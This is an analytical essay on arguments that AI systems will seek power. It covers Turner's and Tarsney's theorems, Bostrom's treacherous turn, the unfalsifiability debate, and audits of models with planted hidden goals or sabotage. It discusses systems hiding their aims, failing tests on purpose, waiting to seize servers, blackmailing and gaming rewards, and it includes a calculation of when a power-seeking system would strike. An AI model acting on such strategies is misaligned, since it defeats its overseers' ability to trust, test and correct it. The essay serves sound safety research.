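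Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position can be better for an expected utility maximiser. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. How much an agent would risk for it depends on what the agent already has. Suppose absolute power has a utility of 1 and a failed attempt to get it has a utility of 0. An agent that expects 0.95 without trying should try only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent, whereas an agent that expects 0.1 should try if its chance is above 10 per cent. Tarsney thinks we can learn relatively little from his results about AI systems that have many rivals, as even the most powerful people do today.

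Even absolute power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, but would each accept anything one of the others suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, so a prediction that an AI system will disempower people also depends on its goals and theirs.

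### Counting the places where an agent can end up

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about shutdown. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, as in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. They asked which actions are best for most of the reward functions the agent might have.

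Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it off for good, or stay on and settle permanently in one of two rooms. The agent is so far-sighted that only the state it ends up in matters. If the rewards for the three lasting states are independent random draws from the same range, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent does best to stay on in two cases out of three. If it could settle in any of 99 rooms, it would do best to stay on in 99 cases out of 100.

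Their theorems hold even if the rewards aren't random. Any three different rewards, such as 3, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the three lasting states in six ways. The highest reward goes to the off state in two of the six and to one of the rooms in the other four. So whatever rewards the designers chose, most rearrangements of them favour staying on, which is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most". They apply the result to Pac-Man, in which death leads to a single "game over" state while a surviving player can end up in thousands of others. For most reward functions it is best not to die straight away, although few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

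They define power separately from this result. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average covers all the reward functions that the agent might have. V\*(s) is the most reward that the agent can collect in total if it starts from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks in value for each step the agent has to wait, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average for each step. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one draw. A room from which the agent can also move to the other room and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

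Turner and colleagues say that seeking power is not automatically the best policy, even though this definition measures how well an agent can do from a state. In their counterexample, an agent can reach three lasting states from one position and only two of those three from another. The first position has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that wants either of the shared states gets there sooner through the second position, so moving to the more powerful position is best in only one case out of three. A position can therefore have more power, because agents do better from it on average, even though fewer agents do best by moving there.

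Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies and that their theorems didn't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the theorems to many other ways of making decisions and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

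### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that designers could reverse the result by changing what happens at shutdown. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has three states and staying on still leads to two rooms. There are now five lasting states, so a far-sighted agent with independent random rewards does best to enter Dreamland in three cases out of five. With a large enough Dreamland, nearly every agent would go there.

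Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to prevent resistance to shutdown. If they say that an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the method of counting that their own result depends on.

An intelligent agent would probably value Dreamland's states similarly. If all three always had the same reward, they would count as one state, and the agent would again do best to stay on in two cases out of three. But the two rooms may also be much alike, which raises the same question about them. The theorem follows from the list of states and how the rewards vary across them, and a theorist chooses both. Economists face a similar problem when they can make choices look consistent by describing the options more finely, although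 Thorstad doesn't draw this comparison.

Tarsney's definitions suggest a better reply to Dreamland. An agent that stays on could count sheep too, so it can still reach every outcome Dreamland offers, however many states Dreamland has. But this reply works only if counting sheep by choice is the same outcome as counting sheep after obeying an order to shut down. A system that cares about doing what its operators ask would treat these as different outcomes, so staying on would no longer offer everything that shutting down does, and Proposition 1 wouldn't apply.

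Gallow's examples also show that much depends on how outcomes are described. In one, an agent can take a prize on any day, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. With ten prizes and random desires, waiting on the first day is best in nine cases out of ten, because the first prize is the agent's favourite in only one. Gallow concludes that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

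This bias can work against survival. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If each way the game can go counts as a separate outcome, most of the agent's possible plans begin with a round of roulette. An agent that has random desires and sticks to its plans is then much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal. If the only outcomes were life and death, half of agents with random desires would prefer life and take the safe option.

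### Rearranged goals and actual agents

Thorstad's main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of outcomes. In his terms, the theorems mostly support Goal Realization (power would help with many goals) rather than Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to seek it). An agent acts on the goals it has, even if most rearrangements of those goals would favour something else.

He compares this with a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn the man into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. The number of crimes open to him doesn't matter either. If he could also blackmail or murder her, 18 of the 24 ways to assign his four values to the four acts would put a crime at the top, but he would be no more dangerous than before.

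The comparison is fair, but it depends on how the man came by his values. His upbringing favoured helping people over robbing them, and training may or may not do as much for an AI system. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system would need only imperfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. He accepts that training sometimes goes wrong, and cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its designers didn't intend this goal, but it wasn't random, since collecting keys had been useful in training. The example is evidence against treating all rearrangements of goals as equally likely, but it also shows that designers can't assume a system will learn the goal they intended.

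Turner and colleagues had raised the same point in a footnote, where they wrote that counting rearrangements gives each of them equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They added that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. Tarsney likewise says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he also thinks the possible harm is so great that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

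Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems are even further from proving this claim. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad notes that an agent that resists shutdown to keep its options open might want those options for a purpose such as saving the whales.

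Even Goal Realization needs an account of what it means to help with a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One candidate is raising the probability that the goal will come about.

### Whether the danger lies in the plans or in the AI

Some AI safety researchers argue that we can judge whether an AI system is dangerous without knowing its goals, because the danger comes from the task. Suppose a system has to find a way to copy a human brain into a computer. If nearly every plan that would succeed also kills everyone, they say, a system that succeeds will probably be deadly, however it works internally.

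Turner argued against this in 2026, although his own theorems are among the best-known support for instrumental convergence. He pointed out that the world determines which plans are possible and how much harder the safe ones are to find, but not which plan a system selects. That depends on what he called the AI's psychology, which includes its goals, its rules of thumb and its method of searching for plans. Suppose 95 of the 100 plans that would work are dangerous. A system that picks a working plan at random will choose a dangerous one 95 per cent of the time. A system that rejects dangerous plans and keeps looking will choose a safe one, though it may take longer or fail more often.

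He made the same point about his own theorems. They assume certain things about how the agent's goals vary and how it turns them into actions, so they too depend on the AI's psychology.

One reply to Turner uses an analogy with gas. Someone who closes a sliding door between two equal containers of gas will practically never trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. In principle, a device could trap more by tracking the particles and moving the door at exactly the right moments, but that possibility doesn't make the explanation a bad one for ordinary doors. In the same way, the scarcity of safe plans might explain why real AI systems would choose dangerous ones, even if a better system could avoid them.

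The reply shows that Turner's point doesn't prove AI systems are safe, though he didn't say that it did. But the explanation works for gas because an ordinary door doesn't select particles. Developers train AI systems to prefer some plans to others, and whether this training selects plans as well as the device selects particles is an empirical question. Turner accepted that the answer might vary with the task, since an AI's psychology matters less when safe plans are very hard to find.

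### Definitions, theorems and empirical claims

The arguments about power combine claims of different kinds, and different things would count against each. The table sorts the main ones.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to get what one wants, at no cost, is worth having | Definition | Nothing |
| A random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that includes every option of another, and more | Theorem (Tarsney) | A mistake in the proof |
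| Most rearrangements of the rewards favour staying on if that leads to more lasting states | Theorem (Turner and colleagues) | A mistake in the proof |
| Using a certain password would widen what a system can do, at little cost to it | Empirical | Operators who would notice and shut the system down |
| Training leaves AI systems with goals that are close to random | Empirical | Trained systems whose goals cluster around what their developers wanted |
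| AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity | Empirical | Capable systems that pass up such power when they could easily take it |

Carlsmith's "almost by definition" is harmless if it refers only to the first claim. But the definition doesn't justify certainty that a system will seize computers, money or territory. Those things are power in the sense that they give a system a wide range of options, and whether they would serve its goals depends on what the goals are and on the downsides of seizing these things.

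Behaviour can't refute Tarsney's theorems. If a system reports the password, one of the theorems' assumptions must be false in this case. The password may have had a drawback, the system may care how it gets its results, or it may not maximise expected utility at all. To find out which, an observer has to study the system and its situation, as Blais and Achen had to ask voters about duty.

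## Can every act of restraint be explained as waiting for power?

A system that reports the password instead of using it may have no use for the extra capacity. Or it may want power very much and expect a better chance of getting it later. A short calculation shows when a system of the second kind would hold back.

Suppose the system could use the password today to try to seize control of the company's servers, with a 0.3 chance of success. Control is worth 100 to it and failure is worth nothing, so trying today has an expected value of 30. If it behaves well for ten periods, its operators will give it more access and its chance of success will rise to 0.8. It discounts later rewards by a factor d per period, so waiting is worth 80 × d¹⁰.

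If d is 0.95, waiting is worth about 48, so the system reports the password. If d is 0.90, waiting is worth about 28, so it uses the password. The choices are equally good when d is about 0.907. An observer with no other evidence about d can therefore explain either choice, by concluding that d is above 0.907 if the system reported the password and below 0.907 if it used it. The observer could also decide afterwards that the system expected its chance to rise to 0.9 instead of 0.8. Waiting would then be worth about 31 even when d is 0.90, which is enough to explain reporting the password.

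A system with no interest in control would report the password too, however patient it was. Restraint therefore can't raise the probability that a system wants control, though it may lower it very little. It lowers it more when the opportunity was more tempting, because a system that wanted control would have been less likely to hold back. Suppose an observer starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a system wants control. If he thinks a system that wanted control would hold back 95 times out of 100 in this situation, his suspicion should fall to about 9.5 per cent after the system reports the password. If he thinks such a system would hold back only 20 times out of 100, his suspicion should fall to about 2 per cent.

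### Patience and the duty term

The factor d is open to the same objection as the duty term, D, in the voting equation if an observer's only evidence for d is the behaviour he wants to explain. There are also other possible explanations in both cases, since habit can explain voting and a lack of interest in power can explain restraint.

But d can't explain as much as D. The same D can explain why a woman votes in one election or in ten, whereas patience explains restraint only while the system's prospects are improving. Suppose the system waits until its chance is 0.8, then waits another ten periods for a chance of 0.9. For the second wait to be worthwhile, d must be above 0.988. If it waits ten more periods for a chance of 0.95, d must be above about 0.995. Once its chance stops rising, any d below 1 implies that it should try at once. A defender could set d at exactly 1, but then the system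 would keep waiting as long as its chance rose even slightly, and might never act.

Riker and Ordeshook also introduced D to repair a failed equation. Bostrom, by contrast, described systems that bide their time years before anyone had a capable system whose good behaviour needed explaining, so he wasn't trying to save a failed prediction, although somebody could use his idea that way now.

### What Bostrom claimed

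The best-known version of the argument comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and it behaves better and better, so they let it out. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a system cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, but strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

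*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the problem with King Lear, who decided how to divide his kingdom by asking his three daughters how much they loved him. The two elder daughters made extravagant speeches, and the youngest refused. A daughter who wanted only the land had at least as much reason to make a speech as one who loved him, so the speeches were poor evidence of love.

Bostrom warns against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. He suggests that a system might accept being shut down because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers who study the failure put more trust in the next system. It might also deliberately fail some harder tests to hide how capable it has become. Any of these could happen, but a defender who could choose among them after the event could explain good behaviour,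 breakdowns, acceptance of shutdown and poor test scores, and would have even more freedom than the observer who chooses d.

Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a sandbox doesn't prove that a system is safe, because it "could be the case" that smarter is safer up to some point and more dangerous beyond it. He doesn't claim that every well-behaved system is waiting for power, and a system in one of his own examples behaves well for years with no plan to hide anything. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it gives good answers and earns money until it is clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

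### A comparison with belief in God

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, examined how Bostrom's argument prevents test results from counting as evidence. Some people say that apparently pointless suffering, such as a deer burning in a forest fire that nobody sees, is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to tell whether the suffering is pointless, since it may serve some good beyond their understanding. Similarly, when engineers want to conclude from many good test results that a system is benevolent, Bostrom replies that it may have long-term plans they can't see.

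Danaher thinks the reply may prove too much. If a system can hide its intelligence as well as its aims, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be biding its time. If that is absurd, Bostrom should revise the idea, but if it is right, people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and should probably stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, and he says that legitimate concerns about AI risk could survive his criticism. He objects that the debate gives too much weight to mere possibilities.

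Danaher also compares the treacherous turn with David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Hume's doubt applies to everything, whereas the treacherous turn concerns a system that wants control and gains by seeming harmless. That incentive gives engineers a specific reason to discount harmless behavior as evidence of safety. The reason applies only to systems that can understand that people are testing them and plan accordingly, and there was plenty of evidence that Watson could do neither. Danaher's objection works best against someone who invokes the treacherous turn without evidence that a system has these abilities.

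### The charge that AI risk arguments are unfalsifiable

Later critics were less sympathetic. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the reasoning of prominent people on both sides, the investor Marc Andreessen regards claims without testable hypotheses as religious speculation. He also thinks the arguments for AI catastrophe contradict themselves, because they involve a system clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow its rules blindly. The second objection doesn't apply to the system with the electrodes, which understands its sponsor but has a different goal.

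The fullest version of the charge is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize. They criticise the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training by anything like current methods will produce systems with goals alien to ours, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The critics say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence, but that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

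Some writers compare the suspicion that friendly AI systems are hiding something to the suspicion that a coworker who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. The cookies don't rule out a poisoning plot, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence. This is a good argument against treating a bare possibility as likely. It is less useful for estimating how likely the possibility is, because people have long experience of coworkers who bring cookies and none of AI systems that could overpower them.

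In the passages their critics quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system's insistence that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because developers trained it to say such things. They do not say there that today's chatbots are secretly plotting. They do use current systems as evidence when the systems misbehave. Their examples include a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a third that called itself "MechaHitler", and they write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts. If so, a lack of such cases would have been evidence against the theory, and they should lower their confidence if the cases become rarer.

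Barnett and colleagues reply that none of the behaviour on the list shows alien goals, because people blackmail and cheat too. S.K.'s line-by-line answer to them, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, points instead to the chatbot GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which people struggle to explain. Both sides can claim the evidence because nobody specified beforehand which behaviour would count as alien.

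The critics object partly to how the theory's defenders handle failed predictions. They say the theory would most naturally predict that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is false rather than unfalsifiable, unless its defenders withdraw the prediction. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of repeatedly withdrawing predictions this way. According to them, the pair didn't foresee that systems as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had always allowed for it.

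S.K. answers that no known AI model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. The calculation with d supports this. If the chance of success today is 0.001, trying is worth 0.1, and a system that expects a 0.8 chance after ten periods will wait unless its d is below about 0.51. Even a very impatient system would behave well while it was this weak. But then its good behaviour isn't evidence for the theory either, so defenders need another reason to think the system wants control.

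### Swindlers, coins and aeroplanes

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already replied to the charge in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a parable about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. A spokesperson for the scheme boasts that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144 per cent of it. His opponent answers that a swindler would also repay the first investors, to attract larger sums. The spokesperson calls this unfalsifiable, because his opponent can't say whether the scheme will collapse within the next two years.

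The opponent replies that if a coin is fair, the next toss has a 50 per cent chance of refuting the theory that it always lands heads, but can't refute the theory that it is fair. That is no reason to believe that the coin always lands heads, and Yudkowsky is right that a theory doesn't become more likely because it is easier to refute. But the theory that the coin is fair can still be tested over many tosses, since a hundred heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence against it. An investor can also check the firm's accounts and learn how often such offers have turned out to be frauds. People who suspect an AI system of waiting for power have no comparable history to consult.

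The many ways disaster could happen raise a similar problem. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, an online discussion, begins with the complaint that Bostrom's book lists so many routes to extinction that a critic who rules one out will always find another. One participant replied that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways, and this doesn't make safety engineering unfalsifiable. That is a fair answer as long as each route has its own support. Daniel Kokotajlo also rejected the complaint, but he conceded that the book was "weakly unfalsifiable", like almost every book, and would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

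Some people who worry about AI reject the claim that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that this claim rests on "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" with many hidden assumptions. He does accept that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and that some of their strange behaviour may become persistent and destructive. He adds that the problem might not appear in testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances. This would also produce good behaviour followed by bad, even though the system had not been waiting for anything.

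A critical response, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says the argument doesn't need those assumptions because "Power is useful for any goal it does not directly contradict". That exception could cover a great deal. If a system wants to act only with its operators' permission, for example, seizing the servers contradicts its goal. The response also states that if AI systems don't get out of control, "it will be because we acted wisely and stopped it from happening". That explanation may well be true, but unless the response specifies beforehand which precautions would be enough, a safe outcome could never count against the prediction.

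### What the waiting claim rules out

Restraint is sometimes a way of waiting for a better opportunity. Swindlers repay early investors, and a burglar may spend weeks learning when a house is empty. The claim that a system will show restraint while weak and seize control when strong would also be false if a system knew it had the best chance it would ever get and did not take it. The prediction is clearest for a system within reach of near-absolute power, which is also where Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive.

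An opportunity that would reveal the system's aims is also one in which it would probably succeed. If its chance of taking control is 0.001, its operators can safely watch what it does, but they learn almost nothing from its restraint. They would learn a lot if the chance were 0.8, but a system that wanted control would then succeed four times out of five. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a gap between before and after, because engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work once it is strong enough to do so.

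Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will also pass through a stage at which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. This stage could provide evidence if systems differ in patience. Suppose a hundred systems want control and have values of d spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95. When the chance of success is 0.3, about 57 of them will try immediately, and about 40 of those will fail where people can see it. If none tries, that would be evidence against the theory. But about 17 would succeed, so operators would want to look for this evidence where little is at stake, such as an extra hour of computing time. The method fails if the hundred systems are copies of one model with the same d, because then either all or none will try.

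Developers may have an earlier chance to detect a system that plans to hide its aims. Danaher notes that Bostrom allows for a brief moment when a system has realised that it should conceal its aims but has not yet done so. Bostrom thinks the system might then quickly hide that realisation too. Developers would have to be looking at the right time, and finding nothing would prove little.

A defender who wants credit for a correct prediction should state, before the system's opportunity comes, how patient he thinks it is and how much opposition he thinks it expects. He might say that its d is at least 0.95, that it believes an attempt today would have a 0.3 chance of success, and that it expects this chance to reach 0.8 after ten periods and then stay there. He must then predict no attempt today and an attempt in the tenth period. If the system still leaves the servers alone after that, he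 was wrong about its patience, its beliefs or its wish for control, and he needs new evidence to tell which.

### Late tests and missing tests

In the discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant asked how anybody could test a claim that some event would be terrible and must never happen, such as a nuclear war that hits hundreds of cities. The person who started the discussion answered that people can explode one bomb in a desert and work out what hundreds would do. He saw no equivalent test for superintelligence, because building one to see how destructive it is might itself be the disaster. If he is right, people may have to decide without the most direct evidence whether to build one. Claims about the danger would then be hard to check but not empty, just as a ban on testing bombs would not have made claims about nuclear war empty.

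The claim that a system is waiting for power becomes empty if its defender would not count any missed opportunity, however good, as evidence against it. A hundred years of restraint at a 0.99 chance of success would then fit the claim as well as an immediate attack, and operators could not use the claim to predict what the system will do. A defender who predicts that the system will try to take power once its chance of success reaches 0.8 has made a claim that could be proved wrong. But operators must decide how much access to give the system before the chance gets that high, and its good behaviour so far will hardly help them, because a patient system that wanted control would have behaved just as well.

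## Can an AI system's goals be known apart from what it does?

Operators who can't learn much about a system's goals from its good behaviour need other evidence. Political scientists asked voters in January whether they had a duty to vote in November, and experimental economists made people want tokens by paying for them. Researchers have tried counterparts of both methods on AI systems, and they can also examine a system's internal workings, which isn't possible with voters. These methods work fairly well on habits that researchers put into a model, but none yet gives operators strong grounds for ruling out a goal that a system picked up by accident and has reason to hide.

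### Giving a system its goal

A developer chooses a system's reward, the score that training uses to adjust the system, before it does anything. She therefore seems better placed than a political scientist to know the goal apart from the behaviour. But training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be the behaviour she had in mind. Thorstad mentions an agent whose score depended on having few dry tomatoes in view. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

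A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Where trees are plentiful, an agent that wants to chop them as fast as possible and one that wants a lasting supply of wood may behave alike and earn the same score. One agent in Thorstad's examples learned fast chopping in such a place and then caused deforestation in new surroundings. Its designers could not have worked out which goal it had from its training record alone, because the record fitted both. A developer who assumes that her system wants what she rewarded is making a testable claim that may be false, like an economist who assumes that people want money.

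Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that capable systems will understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence about what they will do, because a system can know what people want without wanting it, and because GPT-4o was only saying what it would do.

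Developers can also instruct a system to pursue a goal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this on four medical problems, such as detecting heart disease. They told language models how heavily to weigh missing an illness, raising a false alarm and deferring the decision, then used each model's diagnoses to estimate the weightings it was acting on. The estimates usually moved towards the instructed weightings, but some stopped short and others overshot. For OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, the estimates moved the wrong way in one setting out of eight when the model reasoned at length, and in one out of four when it reasoned very little. An instruction is therefore useful evidence of a system's goal, but operators still have to check whether the system adopted it.

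### Planting a goal and looking for it

Vernon Smith knew what the traders in his experiments wanted because he chose how they would be paid. The closest equivalent for AI is to train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then see whether an investigator who doesn't know what it is can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3, which anyone can download. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to.

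An AI agent then investigated every model sixteen times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58 per cent of the time with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

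Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents. On models trained on demonstrations, the tool helped much less, and its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers had used their stronger method of training the model not to confess. A developer looking for a goal that her model acquired by accident doesn't know which of these cases hers resembles.

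Some attempts to plant a behaviour in a model may also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen AuditBench models against a standard fixed beforehand. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. Smith's method similarly required that his subjects care about the money. An investigator who finds nothing may therefore have missed the behaviour, or the model may hardly have it.

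The AuditBench agent also knew that every model was hiding something, so its results don't measure how often it would accuse an innocent one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included innocent models in a blind test at the AI company Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had run about 2,100 test conversations, but its overall summaries and average scores obscured the few that revealed the other two. The human found these by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

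Those saboteurs were not trained to hide, and they misbehaved often enough for an auditor to catch them. The AuditBench models hid more, in that they seldom admitted to their behaviour, but they still displayed it when given a suitable prompt. A system waiting for a good chance to seize control would display nothing until the chance came, and an auditor can't easily stage that chance.

Most of the planted behaviours are also habits rather than goals. Smith's traders wanted money and changed their bids when prices changed, but a model with a habit of flattery need not look for new ways to flatter when the old ones stop working. Tests like these can show that auditors would notice a habit, but not yet that they would recognise a goal that a system pursued by different means in different situations.

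### Asking a system what it prefers

Asking a system about its goals is easy but unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 in which nobody had planted anything. It confessed falsely on four of them, including one about having a hidden objective. So operators can't rely on a confession, or on a denial, since a system with something to hide would deny it.

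Comparisons produce more orderly answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose one of the two. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the utility varies around that average. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

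P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability by means of the bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. Some of the utilities were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

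Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the researchers had created this ranking by not allowing a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with one, it chose "no preference" in every comparison between the eleven countries. They also found that reversing the order of the options changed language models' answers to opinion surveys, often by more than the typical difference between nations.

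It is hard to know which of GPT-4o's answers to believe. Its neutral answers might express real indifference, in which case the forced choices only show how it breaks ties. But developers train models to say that all lives have equal value, so GPT-4o could have learned to give neutral answers while still favouring some countries in its decisions.

The measured link between a model's stated values and its choices can depend heavily on the format of the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values, such as privacy and truthfulness, with how the same models resolved dilemmas involving those values. For one version of Llama, the correlation between the two was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because this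 removed comparisons on which it had no firm preference. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. A researcher who tried all three formats and reported only one could therefore make the link look strong, weak or absent. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, which would prevent this.

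Attaching consequences to the answers can also make them more meaningful. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. Models were more likely to choose the shorter of two jobs when the work was converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius (40 or 80 of them, for example) than when it was writing metaphors or crossword clues in jobs of similar length. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar alternative only about one time in seven.

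No developer would want a model that avoids dull work or awkward truths, and Wang and colleagues doubt that training was meant to produce either tendency. If they are right, someone who knew only the training objectives would not have predicted these goals. They could not test where the preferences came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

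A model's preference between two options might have no influence on anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted about 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. The model ranked that outcome either high or low.

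Promising models an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference to their work. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. The test could detect extra effort, since judges preferred the work of models that were simply urged to do well 77 per cent of the time. The models also did worse work when the promised outcome was plainly harmful, so they were not ignoring the promises. The models' rankings predicted little beyond further answers of the same kind, whereas voters' answers about duty predicted what they did ten months later.

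This should affect how we read Mazeika and colleagues' findings about power. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system and compared the scores with the models' utilities. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power. Larger models ranked coercive power lower, but they also more strongly disliked having their values changed. These results could worry or reassure people about power-seeking, but they come only from models' answers to questions. A model that wanted to seize control and knew to hide it would also rank coercive power low, and a model that ranked it high might never act to get it.

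### Looking inside the system

As a language model works, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in them that go with particular ideas, and such a pattern could be evidence of a goal even if the model never mentioned the goal.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three harmless objectives in each of two models, such as promoting an invented dessert or defending the ancient theory that the planets move in circles upon circles. After setting aside the activity each model shared with a panel of reference models, they found patterns that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model was pursuing a planted objective as when it was answering ordinary questions. When they suppressed these patterns, their measure of the planted behaviour fell from 1 to 0.

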